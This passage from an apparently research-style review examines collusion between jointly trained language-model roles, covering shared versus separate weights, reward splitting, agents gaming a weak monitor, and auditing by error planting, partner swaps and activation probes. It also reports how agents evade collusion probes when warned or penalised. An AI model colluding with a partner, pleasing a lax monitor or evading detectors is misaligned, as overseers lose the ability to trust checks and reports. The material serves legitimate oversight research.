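Paraphrasing changes only the messages between roles. An overseer can also give each role its own weights or change each role's reward. Separate weights can make collusion harder to learn, but they don't change how much reward it brings. In the spot-check example, each role received an average reward of 0.5 when a wrong answer was approved, and that average would be the same if the roles had separate weights. Separate rewards can remove the incentive to collude, even if the roles share all their weights.

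### How far apart can the roles' weights be?

*UnityMAS-O* (2026), a framework for training several language-model roles together, lets developers choose between full sharing, full separation and partial sharing, in which groups of related roles share a model. A generator and a checker have these main options:

| Arrangement | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Shared policy | Nothing | Updates to one role also change the other |
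| Separate adapters on a frozen base | The direct effect of one role's updates on the other | A common base, a joint reward and learning from each other's outputs |
| Separate full copies of one model | That direct effect and the frozen common base | A common starting point, a joint reward and learning from each other's outputs |
| Models from different families | The common starting point as well | Similar training text, a joint reward and learning from each other's outputs |
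| Frozen checker | All learning by the checker | Its existing leniency and blind spots, which the generator can learn to exploit |

Separate policies can build a signal by learning from each other's outputs. In the one-bit example, a signal that has begun to form keeps growing even when the policies are separate. Freezing the checker limits the signal more than separating the policies does, because it fixes c, which measures how closely the verdict follows the generator's wording. If c is fixed at 0.2, the generator can raise the average reward to 0.1 by adapting its wording, but the reward cannot reach 0.5 unless the checker changes too.

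In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, a generator and a checker learned a joint strategy even though they had separate adapters. Using models from different families doesn't guarantee independence either. It usually weakens subliminal learning, but capable models from different companies often make similar errors. In the peer-review game, pairs that used two different models started colluding almost as often as pairs that used the same model.

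OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) trains one model against a varied set of other models, all learning at the same time. Its roles are opposed, but a similar arrangement might make it harder for a generator and a checker to develop a private convention, because the convention would have to work with every partner. But if all the partners trained on the same joint reward, they could all learn the same convention.

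### Opposed roles with shared and separate weights

The most direct comparisons of shared and separate weights come from safety training. An attacker role writes a prompt meant to draw out a harmful response, and a defender role responds. The reward is roughly zero-sum, so the two roles have little to gain by colluding. These experiments therefore test how separation affects learning, not whether it prevents collusion under a joint reward.

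*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a method that trains one shared policy as both attacker and defender. A separate model judges each exchange. The defender earns reward for avoiding harmful responses and for answering harmless questions, and the attacker earns the opposite reward. The trainer computes advantages separately for each role, which the researchers found critical for learning from opposite rewards.

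Liu and colleagues found that the shared policy became safer in all five models they tested. On one benchmark, attacks on the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 succeeded 74.2% of the time before self-play training and 37.2% afterwards. Training only the defender, on a fixed set of attacks, reduced the rate to 50.5%. An attacker trained against a frozen defender also became repetitive, using a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% under self-play. Freezing one role can therefore make training less effective for the other. But they did not compare self-play with training both roles on separate weights.

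La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, compare shared and separate weights for an attacker and a defender. Their method, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, freezes the base model and trains a separate adapter for each role. They argue that sharing weights weakens both roles because the shared weights receive opposing updates, as in debate.

When the defender resists an attack, the update makes the safe response more likely and the attack less likely, and it does the reverse when the attack succeeds. Both changes act on the same weights, and La Malfa and colleagues expect them to interfere until the model reaches a compromise that serves neither role well. They call this self-consistency and suggest it may amount to implicit collusion.

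This is probably better described as interference than collusion, because the attacker gets no reward for becoming weaker. An attacker with its own weights would also stop using prompts that fail. With shared weights, the only difference is that updating one role also changes the other, which can help or hurt.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and compared them with Self-RedTeam on seven measures of how well a model resists harmful requests. The percentages show how often attacks succeeded on one of those measures, so lower is better:

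| Model size | Untrained | Shared policy | Separate adapters | Measures on which separate adapters did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 28.2% | 23.4% | 12.2% | 7 of 7 |
| 7B | 27.9% | 17.8% | 16.9% | 3 of 7, with one tie |
| 14B | 14.6% | 11.6% | 13.1% | 2 of 7 |

Separate adapters were clearly better only for the smallest model. That result has another possible explanation, because Self-RedTeam trained all the model's weights and the new method trained only small adapters. At 3B, full training also lowered average accuracy on reasoning tests from 74.5% to 67.1%, while the adapters left it at 73.8%. Training fewer weights may have protected the small model, whether or not the roles shared them. Testing a single adapter for both roles could have distinguished these explanations, but the comparison didn't include one.

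Self-RedTeam also looks weaker in this comparison than in its own paper. Liu and colleagues report that, for the 14B model, it halved the attack success rate on the benchmark mentioned above. La Malfa and colleagues found that the rate fell by only 22%, from 84.5% to 66.1%, on a benchmark with the same name. Differences in training or testing can evidently matter as much as the choice between shared and separate weights.

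The attackers gained more consistently. In a cross-play test with 100 prompts, attackers with their own adapter succeeded against shared-policy defenders 17% of the time at 3B and 18% at 7B. Shared-policy attackers succeeded against defenders with their own adapter 6% of the time at both sizes. At 3B, part of the difference came from the shared-policy attacker's frequent failure to write a usable prompt.

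Separate weights cannot fix a badly designed reward. La Malfa and colleagues also show that a defender that refuses every request can be in equilibrium with a strong enough attacker, whether or not the roles share weights. A trainer can discourage blanket refusal by rewarding useful answers to harmless questions, as Self-RedTeam does.

### How strongly do the roles' updates conflict?

La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, measured the interference directly. They had Qwen3.6-35B-A3B play both roles in 500 conversations, half of which began with a malicious goal. For each conversation, they computed the cosine of the angle between the attacker's and defender's gradients. A negative cosine means the two gradients would move the weights in opposing directions.

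Random gradients rarely have a cosine of exactly 0, so the researchers also report z, the cosine divided by its typical size by chance. With the untrained model in both roles, the average cosine on malicious goals was −0.010 and z was −2.53. This conflict cancelled about 0.9% of the squared length of the combined update.

They then had two trained adapters play the roles, but computed the gradients for the shared base model. The cosine between the gradients was −0.005 and z was −1.04, so a typical conversation showed no more conflict than chance could produce, though the average over 249 conversations was still distinguishable from zero. This conflict is hypothetical because training did not update the frozen base model.

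The adapters' own gradients had a cosine similarity close to 0, but this adds little, because two separate adapters cannot cancel each other's updates whatever the similarity.

The measured conflict was therefore real but small. It was nearly six times larger when the researchers calculated it from the final verdict alone, so its size depends on how the trainer assigns credit. Small cosines can also add up over a training run, as they did in Kitkana and Arora's digit classifier.

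In one control measurement, the researchers left out the reward and made each role's own text more probable, and the cosine between the roles' gradients rose to +0.059. Under a joint reward, one score multiplies both gradients, so this suggests that the roles' updates would slightly reinforce each other. If the gradients behind the one-bit signal were aligned to the same degree, the signal would grow about 6% faster with shared weights than with separate ones. This figure is only a rough guide, because an attacker and a defender write different things from a generator and a checker.

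### Paying each role for its own work

An overseer can see what two roles have in common by splitting their rewards into two parts, as *Reflections and Fragments* does. If the generator earns R_G and the checker earns R_C, then:

common part = (R_G + R_C) / 2

opposed part = (R_G − R_C) / 2

The opposed part is always 0 under a joint reward, and the common part is constant under a zero-sum reward. Most other rewards contain some of each. In the paper's training, the common part was 0.10 when an attack partly succeeded and −0.15 when the defender refused it, so the supposedly opposed roles had a small shared incentive toward partial success.

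Suppose that the generator earns 1 for an approved answer and the checker earns 1 for a correct verdict. If the checker approves a wrong answer, the generator gets 1 and the checker gets 0. If it rejects the answer, the generator gets 0 and the checker gets 1. The common part is 0.5 in both cases, so the false approval gains the pair nothing and leaves the checker worse off. Under a joint reward of 1 for approval, approving the wrong answer would raise the common part from 0 to 1.

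The trainer has to keep the two rewards separate for this to work. If both roles received the sum of the two rewards, the checker would earn 1 whether it accepted or rejected a wrong answer, so it would have no reason to reject one. But the roles don't need separate weights. Luo and colleagues nearly eliminated collusion between agents that shared a policy by rewarding verdicts only when they rested on evidence.

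Paying each role for its own contribution is more difficult when one role's success depends on the other's. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, studied a searcher that collects documents and a generator that answers a question from them. The generator also acts as a checker, because it can decline to answer if the documents seem insufficient. Let s be 1 if the documents are sufficient, v be 1 if the generator declines, and a be 1 if its answer is correct, with each of them 0 otherwise. The rewards are:

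searcher: s(1 − v)

generator: sa + (1 − s)v

If the documents are insufficient, s is 0 and the searcher earns nothing, whatever the generator does. In that case, the generator earns 1 for declining and 0 for answering. Neither role can gain from lenient checking, even though one model plays both. If the documents are sufficient but the generator answers wrongly, the searcher still earns its reward.

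With Qwen3-8B, this method answered 47.2% of questions correctly on average across seven benchmarks, compared with 45.6% for the best alternatives. When Park and colleagues rewarded the searcher for the final answer instead, which is close to a joint reward, its searches improved more slowly.

The new rewards could make the generator too strict, since it can easily earn reward by declining. To counter this, the researchers added irrelevant documents to sufficient ones, which taught the generator to accept imperfect evidence.

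The decoupled prover-verifier game separates rewards by dividing the generator's job. The trainer first teaches a solver to get correct answers and then freezes it, so the solver is never rewarded for passing the checker. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solutions as checkable proofs and also plays the sneaky role. The checker is a smaller model from another family.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, the solver was correct on 57.0% of grade-school math problems, and the translated solutions were correct on 56.9%. A model trained in the ordinary version of the game, where one role must be both correct and convincing, reached 22.3%. That model wasn't given space to reason before writing its proof, which may explain some of the gap.

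Faithful translation also preserves the solver's mistakes, so about 43% of the translated solutions had wrong answers that the checker would need to catch. The researchers did not test whether people found the proofs easier to check.

### Dividing a weak monitor's reward

These methods rely on known answers or on evidence that a program can verify. *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor* (Andrew Park, 2026), a small student project at Stanford, examined what happens when the only reward comes from a monitor that the agents can fool. Three copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each with its own adapter, discussed programming problems and submitted code. A smaller frozen model, Llama 3.2 3B, read the discussion and the code and gave a score from 0 to 1. It never saw the tests that determined whether the code worked.

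Park varied only how the trainer divided this score among the three agents. Under the joint rule, each agent received the whole score. Under the counterfactual rule, an agent received the team's score minus the score the team got when the agent's contribution was replaced with a newly sampled one. Under the third rule, the monitor graded each agent separately. A single agent trained alone served as a baseline. The table shows averages over five training runs, with standard errors, on 50 problems that the agents had not trained on:

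| Rule | Code that passed the tests | Monitor's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 0.58 ± 0.12 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Joint reward | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Counterfactual reward | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.63 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |
| Separate grades | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |

Separate adapters did not keep the team from earning undeserved reward under the joint rule. Separate grades did not prevent this either, because the same monitor assigned them all. It gave an average of 0.61 to code that failed the tests and 0.73 to code that passed, and its explanations often praised the team's process and presentation. When the monitor's score is split into three, each agent has its own chance to earn reward for those qualities.

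The counterfactual rule almost closed the gap, but this result might not last through longer training or carry over to other models. If an agent's text doesn't influence its teammates, the replacement score doesn't depend on what the agent wrote, so subtracting it leaves the average update in the same direction as under the joint reward. In theory, then, the rule should make learning less noisy without removing the incentive to please the monitor. This argument applies only approximately here, because the agents in this experiment did respond to each other.

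The gaps are also weak evidence of collusion. A single agent had a gap of 0.16, and its difference from the team's 0.25 is within the margin of error. When Park replaced one trained agent with an untrained one, the monitor's score changed by at most 0.03 in any of the teams. A private convention between the agents would probably have broken down after the swap. The study's "collusion probe", a simple text classifier, could often tell from the discussion whether the monitor had given too high a score, but it did best on the single agent, which had nobody to collude with. More likely, each agent learned to write code and comments that looked good to a weak judge.

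### What the remedies cost

Rewarding a checker for correct verdicts requires someone to know which verdicts are correct. In the search experiment, the trainer judged the documents mainly by looking for the known answer in them, and the decoupled game also used known answers. An overseer with an answer for every problem could score the generator directly. A trained checker is more valuable on problems without known answers, where the overseer has to trust that the honesty the checker learned in training will carry over.

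The counterfactual rule avoids this need but requires one extra evaluation by the monitor per agent for every attempt, which made runs with this rule the slowest in Park's study.

Separate weights add little memory if they are adapters. In *Reflections and Fragments*, the adapters and the data needed to train them added about 0.5 GB, while each copy of the base model took 72 GB. Training a full model for each role takes far more resources. However, adapters can be unstable, and some runs in *The Attacker in the Mirror* collapsed into repetitive or nonsensical text.

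Separation can also waste training data, because each policy learns only from its own role's text. Learning from every role's data was a major advantage of shared weights in the StarCraft experiments, but language models don't follow the same pattern consistently. In the runs by Zeng and colleagues, separate adapters usually learned faster. However, when several generators worked in parallel on mathematics and shared one adapter, accuracy at the two larger model sizes peaked and then declined. The trainer updated that adapter once per generator at every step, and merging those updates delayed the decline in the one run where the researchers tried it. Zeng and colleagues also cite *Stronger-MAS* (2025), where the better choice between shared and separate policies depended on the task and model size.

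## How can an auditor tell collusion from honest agreement?

A checker that approves every answer may be colluding with the generator, or the generator may always be right. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so to tell the cases apart, an auditor needs to know some of the right answers, change one role while keeping the other fixed, or look at the model's internal activity.

### What approval rates can prove

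Suppose a checker approves 95 of 100 answers, and the auditor knows from other evidence that 85 of the 100 are correct. Even if the checker approved all 85 correct answers, its other 10 approvals went to wrong ones. Only 15 answers are wrong, so the checker approved at least two thirds of them. It may have approved all 15, in which case it also rejected 5 correct answers. If a is the approval rate and c is the share of correct answers, the smallest possible share of wrong answers that the checker approved is:

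(a − c) / (1 − c)

The auditor doesn't need to know which answers are wrong, so the two rates can come from separate sources. But small errors in c change the result a lot. If the 85% comes from grading a random sample of 200 answers, the true figure could plausibly be from 80% to 90%, and the minimum share would fall from 75% to 50% across that range.

The formula also cannot detect leniency when the approval rate is no higher than the share of correct answers. When Luo and colleagues ran the peer-review game devised by Shi, Zhang and Yang, 87% of the work was correct and agents accepted only 72.5% of it overall, yet they accepted most of the faulty pieces. An auditor who can match verdicts to answers should count the false approvals directly.

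If the checker approves many wrong answers, its checking is weak. An auditor can investigate why by giving the same answers to the version of the checker from before joint training. Suppose the trained checker rejects 3 of 15 wrong answers. If the old checker rejects 9 of them, training made the checker more lenient. If the old checker also rejects only 3, the generator's errors have probably become harder to find.

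### Planting known errors

An auditor can also insert errors into correct answers and mix the altered answers in with ordinary work. The auditor then doesn't have to wait for the generator to make mistakes, and knows exactly what the checker should find. If the checker rejects all 100 of 100 altered answers, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 3% of errors of that kind.

The guarantee covers only errors like the planted ones, under the conditions of the test. A message limit had led Cahyono's colluding pairs to stop checking, and they rejected nearly all planted faulty work only after Cahyono lifted it. Changing the conditions in this way can make a colluding pair look sound. Planted errors may also be cruder than the generator's own, or look out of place in its text.

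An auditor can also compare how the checker handles the same error in text from different sources. If the checker misses the error in its partner's writing but catches it in another model's, it may be responding to a hidden signal or favouring a familiar style. If it misses it in both, the checker is lenient in general or cannot detect the error.

### Swapping partners

Swapping in a partner from another training run helps to separate these explanations. Suppose runs A and B each produced a generator and a checker. The auditor gives both generators the same faulty arguments to write up, and both checkers judge both sets of texts. The percentages in this constructed example show how many of the faulty answers each checker approves:

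| Possible explanation | Generator A, checker A | Generator A, checker B | Generator B, checker A | Generator B, checker B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A is lenient | 70% | 20% | 70% | 20% |
| Generator A is persuasive | 70% | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| Each pair has its own convention | 70% | 20% | 20% | 70% |
| Both pairs have the same problem | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

In the third row, approval depends on which generator is paired with which checker, as success did for the Hanabi agents. A helpful convention would also make results depend on the pairing, but it would help the checker catch errors. If generator A numbers its steps in a way that checker A has learned to follow, checker A should catch more of generator A's errors than a checker that hasn't learned the convention.

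The last row could mean that both checkers are lenient, or that two runs from the same starting model reached the same convention. Adding an untrained copy as a third checker would show whether training caused the problem. A model from another family might reveal a blind spot that the copies share.

This test can miss a signal that depends on the generator's private information. If a generator marks only the errors it predicts the overseer won't test, an auditor who gives it a faulty argument may never trigger the signal. Letting each generator solve problems on its own avoids this, but then the checkers face different errors. A checker that passes all these tests may still be exploitable, and an auditor can look for this by freezing the checker and optimising a generator against it.

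### Measuring what the group lost

*Regret* measures how much worse an outcome is than the best one available. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses regret to audit teams of language models that divide up work, such as software tickets, hospital patients or meeting times. The agents talk, then each chooses its actions. Because the researchers wrote the reward function, they can calculate what any other combination of choices would have earned.

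Let F be the team's intended reward, x* the best joint action and x the action the team took. The team's regret is:

F(x*) − F(x)

If the best division of tickets is worth 10 points and the team's division is worth 7, the regret is 3. Incompetence also causes regret, so the researchers calculate how much each agent could have gained by changing only its own choice. The coalition advantage is the average of these gains for outsiders minus the average for suspected colluders. If outsiders could each have gained 2 points and the suspects only 0.5, the advantage is 1.5, which means the suspects benefited more from the arrangement.

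An auditor needs to measure both the team's total reward and how the coalition does compared with outsiders, because colluders can benefit without reducing the total. In the hospital task, the researchers told some coalitions to favour themselves while keeping the team's reward unchanged. When a coalition included the agent that controls supplies, the team's regret stayed close to that of honest teams, but the coalition usually did better than the outsiders.

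To test whether agents collude without being told to, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents in a team a private channel and left their instructions unchanged. They compared 19 models with and without the channel, and GPT-5.4 rated the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5. The channel raised the average rating by 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but its interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel had no clear effect on what the agents did.

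The researchers call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude but don't act on the plan. Some agents failed even when told to collude. Colluding Kimi-K2 agents gained no significant advantage even when they chose first, although better actions were available.

The evidence for unprompted collusion is weaker than the evidence that words and actions can differ. The advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, about what chance would produce. GPT-4.1 mini gained a significant advantage in a follow-up with 50 runs per condition, but the researchers had chosen that model because its earlier result was high. In one unprompted private message, an agent claims a task and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary cooperation. Even a 2 on the rating scale means coordination that could be normal. The private channel also gave the pair more room to communicate,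 which could matter whether or not the channel was secret.

An auditor would also have trouble applying regret and coalition advantage to a generator and a checker. Calculating regret requires a known reward for every possible outcome, but the overseer relies on the checker in exactly the cases where those rewards are unknown. Coalition advantage compares suspects with outsiders, and there are no outsiders when the generator and checker are the only two roles.

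### Looking at several agents' activations together

An auditor with access to the model can examine its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict something from them. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* describes probes that look for collusion across a group of four agents. For each agent, the probe calculates:

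s = z · d

Here z is the agent's standardised activations and d is the direction that best separates colluding agents from honest ones in the training examples. The researchers then combined the four scores in several ways. One method takes the highest score, and another subtracts the average of the lowest two from the average of the highest two. A third does not use s and instead measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another.

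The training examples came from 50 committee scenarios in 17 fields, including medicine, finance and hiring. In the collusive version of each scenario, the researchers told two of the four members to steer the vote towards a particular option and hide their coordination. They discarded runs in which the two failed to vote together or showed no sign of coordination, which left 36. They then tested the probes on six other kinds of task, such as code review and news reporting, and on a card game in which one player secretly informs another through ordinary conversation.

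The table shows the best method's detection score for each model. The score is the probability that a random colluding run ranks above a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing:

| Model | Held-out committees | Card game | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.72 |

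These scores somewhat overstate how well an auditor would do, because an auditor wouldn't know in advance which method would work best. On the other tasks, comparing activations was the best method for GPT-OSS-20B but scored only 0.48 for Qwen3-32B. A method with a high score can also perform poorly when false alarms must be rare. With false alarms limited to 1%, the best method for Llama caught only 38% of colluding runs on those tasks.

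Models that read only the conversation did much worse on the card game unless the researchers told them what to look for. The University of Oxford's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* quotes Carissa Cullen, one of the researchers, as saying that Claude Sonnet 5 marked every run as collusive when asked to look for suspicious behaviour. Given examples from the same game, it classified all 40 runs correctly. Given examples from the committees, which were closer to what the probes had, it caught 11 of 20 colluding runs and raised no false alarms.

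### Told to collude, or deciding to?

In this benchmark, every colluder was instructed to collude and no honest agent was, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested for this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused it.

A probe trained by the published method could not tell colluders from refusers, scoring 0.46. When the researchers included refusers in its training, the score rose to 1.00, but the refusers' prompts contained an extra sentence saying that they had declined. When the researchers removed that sentence and the private messages, the score fell to 0.61. The same test on a second task and on two other models gave scores of about 0.75 to 0.80, so the extra sentence accounted for much of the signal but not all.

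The researchers also gave agents identical prompts that let them decide whether to collude. A probe trained to separate agents that joined from those that refused still scored 0.73 after they removed the instruction. This suggests that the activations contain some trace of the decision. However, even the best version of this probe caught only 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Scoring a run after the vote can also inflate results. At that point, a simple rule that looks for votes for the colluders' option scores 0.990 without examining any activations, but the same rule detects nothing before the vote. A similar risk arises with a generator and checker, because a detector that sees the verdict may learn little more than that colluding checkers often approve.

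### Comparing a pair with outsiders

A probe also needs labelled examples of collusion, which an auditor may not have. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, propose a method that doesn't need them. They translate each agent's activations into a weighted list of words that the model is disposed to say. For each pair of agents, they then look for concepts that the two share more strongly with each other than with the rest of the group. Let g_ij be how strongly agents i and j share a concept. In a group of N agents, the pair's score for that concept is:

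g_ij − [the sum of g_ik + g_jk over every other agent k] / 2(N − 2)

The method counts negative values as zero. Subtracting the average removes concepts that all the agents share because of the task. Averaged over four models, the method scored 0.991 on the card game and 0.921 on the committees, where trained probes scored 0.993. On tasks where agents had different roles, it scored 0.519, which is close to guessing. Honest agents in related roles also share concepts that the others lack, and each agent was observed only once on those tasks.

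That is a serious limitation for a generator and its checker, which have different roles by design. With only two agents, N − 2 is zero and the formula is undefined. An auditor could add other copies of the model as outsiders, but the comparison would mean little unless those copies did comparable work.

### Would these probes find collusion that training produced?

The results so far conflict, and an auditor's success may depend largely on what training leaves in the model. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned an adapter on the replies of agents that had been instructed to collude, but removed the instruction from the training data. The fine-tuned agents voted for the colluders' option 96% of the time, although no prompt mentioned collusion. A probe trained only on instructed agents distinguished the fine-tuned agents from agents whose adapter was trained on honest replies, with a score of 0.995.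 A goal stored in the weights can therefore produce activations similar to those an instruction produces.

But the alarm threshold set on instructed agents didn't transfer to the adapters. The probe flagged every run with the collusive adapter, but also 21% of runs with the honest one. The probe trained on agents' decisions raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the collusive runs. The collusive adapter had also learned by imitating examples of collusion, which a joint reward doesn't supply, so the first probe may have detected traces of the colluders' writing rather than a goal.

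Probes did worse on the peer-review game, where nobody told the agents to collude. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, three of the five methods scored about 0.5 and the best scored 0.73. Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50, while a classifier that counted words in the messages scored 0.89. They attribute this to agents discussing the collusion openly. The other study found explicit collusive reasoning in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, but it examined only the agents' explanations of their verdicts and their later reflections, not every message. A word-counting classifier can also pick up phrases that tend to accompany acceptance, even if no agent proposes colluding.

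Lenient checking may be especially hard to find this way. A checker can gradually learn to approve more answers without any secret goal, so a probe for concealed coordination may have nothing to detect. A probe for whether the checker has recognized an error would be more useful. If it has recognized the error and approves the answer anyway, the approval is not an honest mistake. If it hasn't, the two roles may simply share a false belief. An auditor could train such a probe on planted errors, although none of these studies tried it.

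### When the detector becomes part of the reward

An overseer with a good detector may be tempted to penalise whatever it flags. If R is the original reward, D is 1 when the detector fires and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty, the new reward is:

R − λD

Training can raise this reward by making the roles stop colluding, or by making them collude in ways that the detector misses. In the earlier spot-check example, approving a wrong answer earned each role an average of 0.5 more than rejecting it. With a penalty of 1 and a detector that catches 86% of false approvals, this difference becomes 0.5 − 0.86 = −0.36, so colluding earns less than rejecting. But if one form of collusion triggers the detector only 30% of the time, it still earns 0.2 more than rejecting, and training will reinforce it.

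A probe like this may be easy to evade because it depends on a single direction in the activations, and Qwen3-32B's activations have 5,120 dimensions. When Mohsin and Rahman erased their probe's direction from colluders' activations, the rate of successful collusion fell from 41% to 26%. The direction therefore contributes to collusion, but agents could still collude without it.

Prompting alone weakened detection. The probe caught 87% of attempts when agents knew nothing about it, 71% when the researchers warned them about a monitor, and 55% when the researchers also told colluders to evade it. Much of the loss came from a general drop in the probe's scores, so resetting the threshold recovered much of it. Training agents against the probe, which the researchers didn't do, could cause a larger or more lasting loss. In the experiment by Skaf and colleagues, a model penalised for using certain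 words replaced them and kept recording the same information.

Training against a detector also makes the lack of an alarm weaker evidence of honest agreement. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a pair is colluding, and the detector catches 86% of colluding pairs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If it doesn't flag the pair, the chance of collusion falls to about 3%. If training has reduced the share of colluding pairs it catches to 10%, the chance falls only to about 19%.

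Even when the detector is kept out of the reward, a colluding model can still pass if the developer retrains it every time the detector flags collusion. If every run produces collusion and the detector misses 14% of cases, a run will pass after about seven attempts on average. An auditor can reduce this risk by withholding some tests from the developer and using them rarely.

It is safer to reward the checker for catching planted errors, because the overseer knows they are errors. The checker might still learn to recognise planted errors and reject only those. To test for this, the auditor can train a separate classifier to tell planted errors from the generator's own. If the classifier succeeds, the checker may be able to do the same.
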